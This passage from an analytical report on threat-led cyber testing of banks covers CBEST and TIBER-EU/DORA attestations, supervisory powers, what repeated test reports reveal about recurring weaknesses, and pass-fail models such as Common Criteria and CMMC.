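In CBEST, supervisors belong to the regulator's team. The Bank of England counts a test as CBEST only if they can oversee the results and the remediation plan throughout planning, execution and review. A British firm therefore knows from the first meeting that it is talking to its supervisor. This may make the firm more guarded, but it avoids any misunderstanding about who will learn of the results.

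The ECB's documents differ in emphasis. In its framework of January 2025, the ECB describes a test as "a learning experience for self-improvement" and asks supervisors to follow up the results "in the appropriate spirit". In its later guide for large banks, it wants a test to provide a learning experience but also to serve as "an effective supervisory tool". The framework already allowed authorities to adopt TIBER-EU for supervision, so the guide is not a complete reversal.

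One sentence in the guide comes closer to a verdict than anything in the framework. The ECB writes that the objective is "not simply to indicate whether or not" a significant institution (the ECB's term for a large bank) "meets the requirements" but also to show the bank its strengths and weaknesses. "Not simply" implies that checking compliance is one of the aims. The guide does not specify which requirements, and they could be rules for running the test rather than security standards.

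The ECB also does not define the "appropriate spirit". One workable reading is that a supervisor should not punish a firm for what the testers found, but may punish it for hiding a finding or missing a repair deadline without good reason. Firms could then be honest about their weaknesses but would still have to fix them. But the ECB has not promised this, so a bank's lawyers could reasonably advise caution.

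### The powers behind the discussion

Supervisors can back up their requests with legal powers. Springlex's *Article 50 Administrative penalties and remedial measures*, an unofficial copy of that part of DORA, lists the minimum powers that an EU authority must have. It can:

- obtain any document it considers relevant, inspect the firm's premises and summon its representatives to explain themselves;
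- require the firm to correct a breach of DORA;
- order the firm to stop a practice, temporarily or for good;
- take measures, including financial ones, to make the firm comply;
- publish a notice that names the firm or person responsible and describes the breach.

Subject to national law, authorities can also act against board members and other individuals responsible for a breach. Authorities must give reasons for their decisions, and firms can appeal. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) found that maximum fines differ considerably between member states, so two banks could face very different penalties for the same breach.

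These powers apply only when a firm has breached a rule. Losing a flag is not itself a breach, because no rule requires a firm to keep the red team out. But DORA requires firms to manage their technology risks properly, and a finding can be evidence that a firm has failed to do so. Article 24 also requires firms to have procedures for fixing all the problems that tests reveal, so a bank that filed its remediation plan and then didn't act on it would have a much weaker defence than one that had only lost its flags.

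British regulators have a similar range of powers, none of them specific to CBEST. A fairly mild one is the skilled person review, in which an outside expert examines part of a firm for the regulator. A supervisor who doubted a bank's claim to have closed a finding could use such a review to check. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) commissioned three reviews in the second quarter of its 2025/26 year, including one about technology and information management, according to Financial Institutions News (2025).

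The PRA can also restrict what a firm does. According to a law firm's briefing, *Former chief executive of bank fined for failing to take reasonable steps*, the PRA barred Wyelands Bank in 2019 from making further payments to its owner's group and restricted it from accepting deposits. The PRA later found that the bank had exceeded its limits on lending to connected borrowers. Such an order would be drastic after a penetration test, but a regulator could use the same power to stop a bank from launching a new service until it had fixed an old one.

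Supervisors can also impose fines. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2026) to the Bank of London and its parent company imposed a £2 million penalty. The bank's breaches included failing to act with integrity and failing to act prudently.

Senior managers in the UK can be personally liable. Each has a statement of responsibilities, and regulators can investigate whether the manager took reasonable steps to carry them out. In its enforcement policy, the Bank of England commits to holding individuals to account. WTW's *PRA enforcement action under SM and CR the first of its kind* (2023) describes a case against a bank's chief information officer after the bank moved its customers to a new computer system and ran into problems, some lasting months. His statement of responsibilities covered the design and management of the move.

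The regulators address CBEST's lessons to the same kind of manager. Supervisors sent the letter in the Bank of England's *2022 CBEST thematic findings* (2023) to the senior manager responsible for cyber security at each firm. The 2024 edition lists the heads of operations, risk and internal audit among its intended readers. A manager who received such a letter and then missed the repair dates in their firm's plan would find it harder to argue that they took reasonable steps.

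Bank supervisors such as the ECB and the PRA can also require a bank to hold more capital, the owners' money that absorbs its losses, if it manages its risks badly. Technology is one of the risks they consider. The EU testing rules do not link capital to test results, so a bad test could affect a bank's capital requirement only as one of many pieces of evidence in the supervisor's wider judgement of the bank.

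None of the British cases above arose from a CBEST test. They concern a computer migration, excessive lending and misconduct, so they show that the powers are real but not how readily regulators would use them after a red team's report. Outsiders might find it hard to recognise a case that did start with a test, because the results are confidential and supervisors can press for faster repairs in private.

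### What the attestation contains

The attestation is a short document. The European Commission requires it to include:

- the start and end dates of the test, and the length of the attack in days;
- the critical or important functions in the test, and any that the testers did not get to;
- other firms and suppliers that took part;
- whether the firm used its own employees as testers;
- whether it used a special exception for outside providers who do not meet all the requirements;
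- other authorities involved, and their roles;
- the documents that the authority examined.

The regulation cites Article 5(3) for the exception, but Article 5 has only two paragraphs, and the exception is in Article 7(2). The ECB's template repeats the mistake, so anyone who looks up the reference in an attestation won't find the paragraph it cites.

The list does not include the flags the testers reached, the leg-ups they needed or the weaknesses they found. The authority reads about all of these when it checks that the firm followed the procedure. The template in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025) names eight documents that the authority examines for this check, including the red team's report, the defenders' report and the remediation plan.

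The attestation template has spaces for the date and for an official's signature, name and position. The ECB's framework is slightly inconsistent about who signs. In one place it is the test manager and in another it is the authority, although under the framework the test manager also acts for the authority in day-to-day decisions. For large euro-area banks, the test manager gives an opinion on whether the bank qualifies, and the ECB issues the attestation. If several authorities took part, the lead authority provides it.

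The ECB also advises authorities to check whether an attestation is an administrative decision under their national law. If it is, the firm may be able to appeal, and it might do so if the authority refused to issue an attestation.

### Recognition in other countries

DORA requires authorities to issue attestations "in order to allow for mutual recognition", so that a bank does not have to repeat the test in each country. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU* web page, 20 countries have adopted the TIBER-EU framework, including Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which are not in the EU.

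Authorities in other countries where the bank operates can see more than the attestation if the bank's home authority decides to involve them in the test. The European Commission gives them 20 working days to respond after the home authority announces the test. They can assign their own test manager or observe the test. Observers receive the scope document, the test summary, the remediation plan and the attestation.

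Authorities that took no part in the test can also agree to share results. The ECB then wants the firm to give them the summary, the remediation plan and the attestation together. Suppose a Frankfurt bank sends all three to a regulator in Madrid. The regulator learns from the summary and the plan what was wrong with the bank's defences, and from the attestation only that these findings come from a proper test.

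The ECB does not count a large bank's voluntary TIBER-EU test as its compulsory DORA test, even if the procedure was the same. It has a separate attestation template for each kind of test, and only the DORA version confirms that the test met the legal requirements.

CBEST ends with supervisors tracking the repairs and has no attestation step. British regulators can arrange a test jointly with foreign ones if they agree on this at the start. Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, compared TIBER-EU with schemes from the UK, Hong Kong, Singapore and Canada in *Comparing the TIBER-EU Framework with Other Established Non-EU TLPT Frameworks* (2026). It found the British and Canadian schemes the most similar to TIBER-EU, largely because regulators lead them. However, the MFSA made the comparison to help judge testers' experience, and it stresses that similarity is not regulatory equivalence. A British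 bank could not use the comparison to claim that a CBEST test replaces one under DORA.

### When an authority refuses

The ECB describes four kinds of situation in which a test manager may declare a test invalid: a provider fails to do its job as the framework requires; the firm or a provider compromises the test, deliberately or through gross negligence; there are strong signs of foul play; or something has damaged the test's quality, safety or secrecy.

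The test manager should warn the control team as soon as a refusal of attestation seems possible, so that the team can still fix the problem. If it can't, the firm may continue the test to learn from it, but will not get an attestation.

At large banks, a control team that suspects a leak to the defenders must tell the test manager immediately. The test manager can then refer the matter to the ECB or conclude that the bank no longer qualifies for an attestation. The ECB can also end a test and order the bank to repeat it. Repeating a test is a serious burden because it can take more than a year and the bank has to hire the testers again. The European Commission requires every firm to include the possible loss of the attestation in its risk assessment before the test, and mentions breaches of confidentiality and unethical conduct as possible causes.

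Telling a defender about the test counts against the firm only when the test manager has not approved the disclosure. It is more serious if the defenders could use the information to prepare.

Suppose that in week 2 the head of the invented bank's control team warns the night shift about the test. The defenders watch the network closely and stop all three scenarios before the testers reach any flags. If the test manager finds out about the warning, the bank can lose its attestation. Had the head kept the test secret, the bank could have received one even if the testers had reached all three flags without help. Cheating to keep the red team out therefore doesn't help a firm get an attestation, and it puts the attestation at risk.

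### Why it is easy to misread

Suppose a large company wants to know whether its payments are safe with the invented bank, and the bank sends it the attestation. The attestation carries the name of a financial authority and an official's signature. It lists payments among the functions in the test and confirms that the bank took part in a test that met DORA's requirements.

The EU requirements that the attestation refers to are about how to run the test, such as the minimum of 12 weeks for the attack. The testers had used a password from a shared folder to prepare a fraudulent payment in the payment system, but the attestation would have been the same if they had found nothing. The company could easily make the mistake of concluding from it that the payment system meets the EU's security requirements.

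The attestation's timing can also mislead readers. The authority issues it after the firm has submitted its remediation plan, without waiting for the repairs. The invented bank has given itself six months to find an owner for every program account, so it could hold a signed attestation for months while some accounts still had no owner. The "end date" on the document is the day the bank delivered its test summary.

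A careful reader can still learn from an attestation which functions the test covered and whether any were dropped during it. The attestation also shows whether the testers were the firm's own employees, which might make a reader less confident in their independence. But to learn the state of the bank's defences, the company would need the summary and the plan. The bank has good reason not to share those, since a thief could use them too.

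The ECB accurately calls the attestation "proof of having conducted the test", but it does so in guidance for authorities and firms, and the company sees only the attestation. A sentence such as "This document is not an assessment of the firm's security" would prevent most misunderstandings, but neither of the ECB's two templates includes one.

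## What repeated testing shows about firms' security

The full test reports are confidential, so most public evidence on whether testing makes firms safer comes from summaries by the authorities that run the tests. The Bank of England's annual CBEST reports are the most detailed.

### Three years of CBEST reports

In its latest report, the Bank of England (2025) counted 469 successful tactics across 13 tests from 2025, or about 36 per test. It classified them using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. For example, testers found passwords on shared drives and then used ordinary remote-access tools to move between machines.

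ATT&CK has fewer than 20 tactics, which are broad goals such as getting into a network or avoiding detection, so the 469 must be separate occasions, not different tactics. One scenario takes many steps, so 36 successes don't mean 36 separate weaknesses in a bank's defences. The Bank does not publish how many attempts failed, how many successes followed a leg-up or how many flags the testers reached. It had not reported on tactics this way before, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

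The written findings are easier to compare, although the Bank groups them slightly differently each year.

| Area | 2023 report | 2024 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords and access | Poorly protected administrator and program accounts; critical servers without a second login check | Weak passwords, some stored as readable text; administrator logins without a second check | Weak passwords, some stored as readable text; too few limits on administrator and program accounts |
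| Patching and configuration | Insecure templates and certificates; passwords left in computers' memory | Unpatched and inconsistently configured systems | Unpatched and inconsistently configured systems |
| Network segmentation | Poorly separated corporate networks; exposure to networks of sister companies | "Flat" networks; development systems not separated from live ones | Critical systems not separated; development systems not separated from live ones |
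| Detection | Too few activity records; too few specialist staff | Poorly tuned alarms; missed data theft; failure to contain testers after spotting them | Poorly tuned alarms; missed data theft; weak inspection of network traffic |
| Staff | Sensitive details in job descriptions and on social media | The same, plus phishing and passwords in shared folders | The same, plus help desks that did not check callers' identity |

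Exposed passwords appear in all three reports. In 2023 the Bank of England found that firms were not searching for passwords in easily accessible internal storage, and in 2025 it found staff routinely keeping them in spreadsheets or open shared folders. The invented bank's worst finding is therefore quite ordinary. Poor network segmentation also appears every year, meaning that networks aren't divided well enough to keep an intruder on one machine from easily reaching the rest. The Bank was already calling network weaknesses "a recurring issue" in 2023. Other recurring problems are poor detection and staff who fall for tricks or reveal too much online.

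Some weaknesses that the Bank of England reported in 2024 aren't among the 2025 findings. In 2024, some firms had noticed the testers but failed to contain them, and some lacked a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone. The Bank still recommends a second check. These changes may be progress, or officials may just have chosen different examples. The reports don't give the number of firms with each weakness.

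Some of the recurrence may come from how the findings were drafted. Officials used nearly identical wording in 2024 and 2025 for several findings, including one about intruders hiding in "seemingly legitimate traffic". The weaknesses were presumably real in both years, but someone who starts from the previous year's text will tend to look for the same problems again.

The 2023 report also describes firms where security staff removed the testers before they could affect an important service. The Bank added that firms with mature security were more likely to disrupt even the most sophisticated attackers. This suggests the tests can be used to tell strong firms from weak ones, but the Bank doesn't explain how it judged maturity. If it relied partly on the test results, the argument is circular. The next two reports give no examples of good defence during the attacks, so readers can't see whether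 good practice is spreading.

### Why the same weaknesses come back

The reports can't show whether the same findings recur because firms ignore their results, since the Bank tests different firms each year and doesn't name them. Suppose a regulator oversees 40 firms and tests ten different ones each year, and every firm permanently removes the passwords from its shared folders after its test. The first four annual reports could still all list passwords in shared folders, because each would cover ten firms that had never been tested before.

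The complaints should become less common once firms are tested again. CBEST has run since 2014, and the Bank's advice on choosing testers assumes that some firms have been tested before, so it is somewhat discouraging that such simple weaknesses remain. But a big bank is always hiring people and installing systems, so even a problem it fixed can return.

Testers also need only one route into a bank, so a bank might remove 99 of its 100 exposed passwords and get the same finding as before, although a thief would now have to search much longer. Testers adapt too, and if their methods improve as fast as the bank's defences, the results will look the same every year.

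The Bank strongly encourages firms to change testers between tests, and regulators will ask those that don't to explain why. New testers are likely to notice different weaknesses. But changing testers makes progress harder to measure, because a firm that does worse in its second test may simply have hired a better red team.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, a 2026 review, recommends writing the attack plan first and executing it identically each time so that the results can be compared. In threat-led tests, the scenarios and the testers' routes differ from firm to firm, which makes the tests more realistic but their results harder to compare.

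There is also no comparable group of untested firms. The authorities select the most important firms for testing, and these probably have larger security budgets and attract more capable attackers than other firms. A comparison of tested and untested firms would therefore mostly show how big banks differ from small ones.

The three reports show that simple weaknesses turn up every year at closely supervised firms. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* drew the same lesson for US banks from the 2024 edition. A decade of testing has not eliminated these weaknesses, but the reports don't show how much worse they would have been without it.

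### Firms' scores for themselves

The threat intelligence scores in the 2025 report are much more flattering than the attack results. Firms' self-assessed scores were above their targets in all four areas. The strongest area was intelligence operations (collecting, analysing and passing on information about attackers), which was one of the two weakest in 2023 and 2024.

Firms may have improved that much in a year, but the Bank may also have tested better firms, or the firms may have scored themselves generously. The Bank doesn't make clear whether it published the scores from before or after the providers challenged them.

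The scores cover only threat intelligence, so beating a target doesn't prove that firms overrated themselves. But anyone who took the scores as a measure of overall security would have been badly misled, because testers succeeded hundreds of times in the same year's tests.

The BIS (Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks) interviewed authorities for *Varying shades of red* (2019), a study of red team testing schemes. One authority told it that these simulated attacks find problems that paper-based maturity assessments miss.

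FS-ISAC, an industry body where financial firms share information about cyber threats, has an index based on tests of firms' defences. According to its *Peer benchmarked threat resilience metrics*, firms are used to fairly high marks from assessments based on interviews and documents, but a first score of 45% to 55% on the index is not unusual. FS-ISAC is promoting its own index, and the two kinds of mark use different scales, so the difference does not measure firms' overconfidence.

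### The Dutch programme

The Netherlands has more years of experience with these tests than any other EU country. Its central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), launched the TIBER programme in 2016, and TIBER-EU grew out of it. *Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience Testing*, by DNB officials Hielkema and Kleijmeer (2019), reports that all of the country's core financial institutions had completed a test and that the authorities had decided each should have a second between 2019 and 2021.

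The second round made it possible to check whether the same firms had improved, but there is no known public comparison of the two rounds.

Hielkema and Kleijmeer conclude that the programme has led to valuable learning, and cite the firms' willingness to keep investing money, time and effort in it. Because participation was voluntary, this is evidence that firms found the tests useful, but not that the firms became harder to break into. In *Tales from the Trenches*, Branderhorst, the programme's head of threat intelligence, also reports that participants recognise its added value, but his slides include no survey to support this.

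The Dutch experience also bears on how much distance supervisors should keep from a test. Hielkema and Kleijmeer recall concerns that firms would be less willing to do a "daring" test if the findings could lead to immediate supervisory measures. DNB therefore put its test team on its central banking side. Firms reported their own results to the supervisor, who received a summary and could read the details at the firm's offices. The concerns are evidence of what people expected, but DNB did not run tests under both arrangements to see whether those expectations were right.

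DNB's head of supervision said in a 2023 speech that DNB had coordinated more than 40 tests in five years, and that in many of them the testers reached critical parts of the firms' systems (Maijoor, 2023, *Managing climate and environmental related risk*, which is about cyber security despite its title). He said firms had strengthened their defences as a result of the tests, but he didn't say whether testers succeeded less often in the later ones.

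The Financial Stability Board's *Peer Review of the Netherlands* (2025), an outside review, counts TIBER among several "market-leading practices". The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and an Australian regulator led the review team. The team relied on a questionnaire that the Dutch authorities filled in and on discussions with them. It judged how the programme was set up and run, but did not measure the security of the firms in it.

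The FSB says that DNB continuously assesses the outcomes of its tests to see where firms need to do more. So DNB may already have much of the data needed to compare first and second tests.

Other central banks also praise their programmes without giving figures. Danmarks Nationalbank's *TIBER-DK/TLPT* describes the tests as a source of "concrete learning", and FSOR, a Danish forum for financial firms and authorities, reports that this learning makes the tested firms more resilient. These organisations run or support the tests, so their assessments aren't independent, though they may well be right.

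### Whether firms fix what testers find

The closest thing to public evidence from retests comes from Japan, where threat-led tests are voluntary. In 2023 its regulator, the Financial Services Agency, began collecting examples of good and bad practice from banks that had done them. Kitahara (2025) describes the results in *Study on the effective conduct of TLPT by financial institutions*.

In one of the bad examples, testers repeatedly found similar problems that could have seriously affected customers, and the fixes had been insufficient. The security department left the problems out of its report to management because they resembled earlier findings. In another, nobody checked whether a weakness found in one system also existed in others, and later testers found that it did.

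In a third example, the test revealed problems that could have had a material impact on the firm's operations, but management heard only that "the results were favorable". The testers had not given a verdict, so someone inside the firm had effectively added one. Reporting findings instead of a verdict does little to help a board if the board never sees them.

Kitahara doesn't say how many firms behaved this way. The tests were also often poor, and some firms had warned their defenders in advance. The examples show that firms don't always fix the problems testers find, which is a reason for a supervisor to follow up on each remediation plan, as supervisors in the UK and the EU do. The examples don't show how well that follow-up works.

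Norway's financial regulator has found the same problem in exercises where firms practise recovering from a disruption. Firms do not systematically fix the weaknesses these exercises reveal, according to *Finanstilsynet publishes 2026 Risk and Vulnerability Report* (2026), a summary by the law firm BAHR.

### Tested firms and later attacks

No public study appears to have measured whether firms tested under CBEST, TIBER or similar schemes later suffer fewer or less harmful attacks. Such a reduction would be the strongest evidence that the tests improve security.

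Research on ordinary penetration tests doesn't fill the gap. *Insider Threats Mitigation* (2024) cites a 2020 study by Williams and Smith, who found that companies with regular penetration tests had fewer incidents caused by insiders. But those companies probably also spend more on other kinds of security, which could explain the difference. Ordinary tests are also narrower than threat-led ones. *Cybersecurity threats in FinTech* (2023), a systematic review of security research on financial technology, calls the use of hired hackers "a missing piece" in the defences that the reviewed papers proposed.

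National trends don't show whether the tests work either. The FSB notes that Dutch banks' reported losses from cyber incidents doubled between 2018 and 2020, while TIBER was running. Attacks were becoming more common and more people were working from home, so the rise can't be blamed on the tests. A fall in losses could also have had other causes.

The number of successful attacks is also small. Maijoor cites DNB studies from 2021 and 2022 in which about 5% of Dutch financial institutions, on average, experienced a successful attack. If 40 tested firms each faced a 5% risk per year, they would suffer about two successful attacks a year, or about one if testing halved the risk. Chance alone often produces a difference that small, so researchers would need many years of data or many more firms to tell whether testing had reduced the risk.

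More firms will be tested repeatedly under DORA. An official quoted in Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026) said that around 80 banking groups had been notified of compulsory tests, but spoke of the lessons as still to come. The first cycle ends in January 2028 and tests are normally three years apart, so most comparisons between a bank's first and second compulsory tests won't be possible until about 2031.

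Authorities could learn something sooner by comparing firms having their first test in a given year with similar firms having their second, and checking how quickly each group detected the testers. This would partly account for improvements in the testers' methods, since both groups would face that year's red teams. Authorities could also ask testers to retry the old attack route a few months after each repair.

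Fear of helping hackers can also keep results from being published. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the ECB, for this reason, named no banks and gave few details of their weaknesses after a different exercise, a 2024 cyber stress test of 109 banks. That concern hardly applies to averages across a large group of firms, such as the average time taken to detect the testers in first and second tests.

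### What other firms can learn from the findings

Findings can help firms that were not tested. The Bank of England warned in its 2025 report that testers had exploited help desks with weak identity checks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre added in the same report that Scattered Spider, a criminal group, had persuaded help desk staff to reset passwords. An insurer that reads this can call its own help desk the same day to test the identity checks. If the Bank had only announced that nine of 13 firms had failed, the insurer would have had reason to worry but would not have known what to check.

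The Bank writes these reports for the whole financial sector, including firms outside CBEST. It warned in 2023 that regulators might use the themes to structure their discussions with firms. A firm with a weakness described in the reports may therefore have to explain it to its supervisor, even if no red team has ever tested the firm.

The ECB wants the same kind of reporting across Europe. It asks each country's test team to analyse all its tests and share the common weaknesses, according to *Closure phase*, an unofficial web copy of part of its framework. The team can also send anonymised findings to a European knowledge centre, which combines them into an overview of the whole sector.

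Dutch firms also share their experiences and improvement plans with each other, according to DNB's *TIBER-NL*. Hielkema and Kleijmeer found that this worked best in small, strictly confidential meetings of experts, who decided during the meeting what to reveal and did so in person instead of in writing. In the Dutch Association of Insurers' interview *Rob Wassink DNB on cyber testing*, a DNB official admits that disclosing a weakness is not easy for a firm, but says that insurers do so in a trusted group.

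Such openness has limits. The FSB warns that people may hold back in large meetings, and in *Confessions of a central bank cyber director* (2023), DNB's Nicole Stolk was still urging Dutch and Belgian firms to share more of their test lessons with each other. Anonymity is also harder to preserve in a small group. Thirteen unnamed firms from across British finance are hard to identify, but if a scheme covered only three companies, their competitors could probably guess which one had a careless help desk.

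An authority that issues verdicts could also publish anonymised findings, as long as its testers record causes and methods as well as the verdict. It would lose the benefit of having those findings only if it recorded each test as just a pass or fail.

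## What a pass-fail verdict needs and how it changes a test

An authority that wants to issue verdicts has to settle several questions that a list of findings lets it leave open.

### What a fair verdict requires

The authority has to set the standard before the test. The invented bank passed under one rule and failed under two others, so an authority that chose its rule afterwards could reach whichever verdict it wanted. US nuclear regulators, for example, define failure before they stage mock armed attacks at power plants.

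The standard also has to specify a kind of attacker. No bank can keep everyone out, so "secure" has to mean secure against someone with a certain amount of time, money and skill. The same bank might deserve a pass against criminals with ready-made tools and a fail against a foreign intelligence service.

Firms that get the same verdict should have faced equally hard tests, but this is difficult to ensure when every firm gets its own scenarios. One partial remedy is to hold the testers' effort constant. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes a European standard that does this for products. The standard defines evaluators' skill levels, estimates the work for each task and sets acceptance criteria. An authority could give every red team the same number of working days, but a small firm would then face a more thorough test than a big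 bank, whose network takes longer to explore.

Leg-ups also need a rule, based on how easily a real attacker could get the same help. Flag B should count heavily against the invented bank, because its payments staff already have the kind of login the testers received. It would count for much less if the control team had handed over an administrator's account.

The last requirement is a consequence the authority is willing to impose. Nobody would believe a threat to close a systemically important bank for losing its flags. A ban on launching new services until the bank passes a second test would be more credible.

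### Common Criteria: a verdict against a stated attacker

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smartcards and firewalls. A laboratory examines the product, and a certification body decides whether to certify it. The laboratory has to determine whether an attacker of a stated strength could exploit any weakness in the product.

The Common Criteria's handbook for evaluators, *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), divides this work into steps. The evaluator checks that the product is properly installed, searches public sources for known weaknesses and studies the product's documents for new ones. The evaluator then lists the weaknesses worth testing and tries to exploit them.

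Each attack gets a rating, called its attack potential, for how much it demands of the attacker. IPA, the Japanese government agency that runs Japan's scheme, describes this rating as the criterion for the pass-fail verdict. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), a guide for one class of product, lists six factors. Nobody rates banks this way, but the invented bank's exposed password shows how the factors work:

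| Factor | What the evaluator asks | The bank's exposed password |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | How long does the attack take? | Days at most, once inside the payments department |
| Expertise | How skilled must the attacker be? | Able to use office software |
| Knowledge | How much non-public information does the attack need? | Very little |
| Access to samples | How many copies of the product must the attacker obtain, and how hard is that? | Does not apply to a bank |
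| Equipment | Does the attack need ordinary, specialised or custom-made tools? | An ordinary computer |
| Window of opportunity | How much access to the target does the attacker need, and how hard is it to get? | A payments employee's login |

The evaluator converts the answers into points and adds them up. The total puts the attack in one of five categories. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that houses Sweden's certification body, lists these as Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High. The product fails if an attacker of the stated strength could carry out any of the attacks.

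This method handles leg-ups better than counting flags does. Evaluators often see design documents that outsiders can't get, but this doesn't spoil the result, because the rating includes how hard it would be for an attacker to get the same information. A red team could likewise accept a login from the control team and then rate how hard it would be for a criminal to bribe or trick someone who has that login.

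A pass only covers attackers up to a set strength. At assurance level AVA_VAN.2, a product has to resist attackers with Basic potential. If the evaluator finds an attack that requires Enhanced-Basic potential, the product still passes, and the evaluator reports a "residual vulnerability". FMV doesn't ask for reports of weaknesses that need even stronger attackers, because an evaluator working at this level would typically not have recognised them. A buyer therefore can't treat the absence of such weaknesses from the report as evidence that the product has none.

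The category names can also mislead. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, notes that smartcard evaluators use different tables and point values from those in the general method. A "Moderate" attack on a smartcard may therefore be harder or easier than a "Moderate" attack on a firewall.

Verdicts also go out of date. The Common Criteria handbook tells evaluators who build on an earlier evaluation to look again at an old weakness if new technology has made it much easier to exploit. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) requires evaluators to repeat their search of public databases if it is 30 days old or more when they finalise their report.

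Products are easier to judge than organisations. A laboratory can keep testing the same version of a smartcard, take samples apart and repeat an attack as often as it likes. A bank hires people and changes its systems every week, and testers have to avoid damaging it. An authority couldn't judge a bank as precisely as a laboratory judges a product under the Common Criteria, but it could still borrow the idea of rating each successful attack by what the attacker needed to carry it out.

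### CMMC: a minimum score and a deadline

The US Defense Department relies on about 200,000 companies, many of which store sensitive government information. It has long required those that hold "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, to meet 110 security requirements. In 2019 its inspector general found that these companies did not meet them consistently. The department responded in 2020 with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it simplified in 2024, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

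CMMC has three levels. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements, and a contractor starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it doesn't meet. The number depends on how much damage the gap could do, as the eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, the online text of the federal rules, explains:

| Requirement | Number | Points lost if unmet | Can the gap stay open for now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gap could lead to serious exploitation of the network or theft of data | 42 | 5 | No |
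| A gap has a specific and confined effect | 14 | 3 | No |
| A gap has a limited or indirect effect | 51 | 1 | Yes, for all but five |
| Second login check | 1 | 5, or 3 if only remote and privileged users have it | No |
| Government-validated encryption | 1 | 5, or 3 if the firm uses other encryption | Only in the 3-point case |
| Written security plan | 1 | The assessor can't complete the assessment | No |

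A firm with only a security plan would score −203. To pass with gaps, a firm needs at least 88 points, which is 80% of the 110-point maximum, and the rules must allow every gap to stay open. A firm with 22 allowed one-point gaps therefore passes conditionally with 88, while a firm with one five-point gap scores 105 and doesn't pass, because the rules don't allow that gap to stay open.

Under the rules in the eCFR, a firm with a conditional pass has to list its gaps in a plan and close them within 180 days, and an assessor has to confirm that it has done so. Otherwise its status expires. According to the Federal Register notice of the final rule, the department can award a contract to a firm with conditional status, before it has closed every gap. After a full pass, a senior manager has to affirm each year that the firm still complies.

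Level 3, for the most sensitive of this information, adds 24 requirements worth one point each. A firm needs a perfect Level 2 score before it can start, and it then needs at least 20 of the 24 points for a conditional pass. Seven of the requirements must be met even for a conditional pass, including having a security operations centre and an incident response team.

In an undated report by Inside Cybersecurity, an official named Ellis said that about 75% of the companies in some 200 government assessments had failed to meet the requirements, and that firms took "way too long" to close their gaps. The department therefore planned to set a minimum score and a time limit for closing gaps. Most of the financial schemes' remediation plans have neither; the firm proposes its own dates.

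Assessors still have to use judgement. They count a requirement as met if it doesn't apply to the firm, if the firm's security plan describes a permanent exception, or if the firm is properly working on a temporary problem. These exceptions are sensible, since a factory machine may be too old to run modern security software. But two assessors could disagree about whether a problem is temporary. While defending the scheme, the Cyber AB, the private body that accredits the assessors, said it wants to reduce "inconsistent conformity interpretations", which suggests that such disagreements happen.

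CMMC doesn't specify an attacker, and assessors don't try to steal anything. One of the five-point requirements is to store passwords only in encrypted form. The file in the invented bank's shared folder would violate this requirement, but an assessor who checked the bank's policy and its main login system might never open that folder. The red team found the file because it was looking for a way to reach the money.

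Cyber Essentials Plus is a simpler pass-fail scheme backed by the UK government. It covers five basic kinds of protection, such as firewalls and prompt software updates, and an assessor tests a sample of the organisation's devices. Certificates last a year. Officials promote the scheme partly on the grounds that certified organisations make far fewer claims on their cyber insurance. This is some evidence that the scheme works, though organisations that volunteer for certification are probably more careful to begin with. It is little evidence of protection against skilled attackers, whom the scheme isn't designed to stop.

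### What a clean test proves

Suppose a red team makes several attempts to reach a flag and they all fail. How much does this reveal about the next attempt?

Assume that there are n attempts, that they are equally strong and independent of one another, and that each succeeds with probability p. The probability that they all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, a success rate is implausible if it would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest plausible rate is therefore the one at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives:

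p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The last column of the table shows the chance that at least one of five later attacks would succeed, assuming this highest plausible rate.

| Failed attempts (n) | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in five later attacks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 63% | 99% |
| 10 | 26% | 78% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 39% |

These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. A bank that stops all three attempts may have excellent defenses, but three attempts are too few to distinguish it from a bank where six attacks in ten succeed.

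The limit falls below 5% after 59 failed attempts and below 1% after 299. A bank that faced three scenarios every three years would need ten tests over 27 years to collect 30 attempts, even if each scenario counted as a separate attempt. By then it would have replaced most of the systems in the first test.

A single success is much more informative than a failure because it proves that a route exists, even if every earlier attempt failed. It doesn't show how often other attackers would find the same route, but the bank can close the route without knowing that.

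The Common Criteria handbook also gives errors in a sample of evidence more weight than their absence. If an evaluator finds no errors in the sample, this gives "some confidence" in the rest. If the sample contains errors, the whole set becomes doubtful, and correcting them may not be enough to restore confidence.

The formula also flatters the bank, because real attempts aren't independent. The same people usually make all of them, with the same tools. If they don't know a way past the bank's login system, the thirtieth attempt will fail for the same reason as the first. Scenarios often share a step, too. If all three begin with a forged email and the bank's filter blocks every one, the bank has learned three times that its filter works and nothing about its payment system. (Leg-ups are partly a remedy for this.)

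Both sides also learn during the test. Compared with a fresh attack, a later attempt benefits from what the testers have learned about the network, but it also faces defenders who are watching more closely because they have just caught an intruder. Nobody can say in advance which effect is larger.

Real attackers are also not equal to the testers. The table gives an upper limit only for the success rate of teams like the one that did the test, so even 299 failures would put no limit on a stronger attacker's chance of success.

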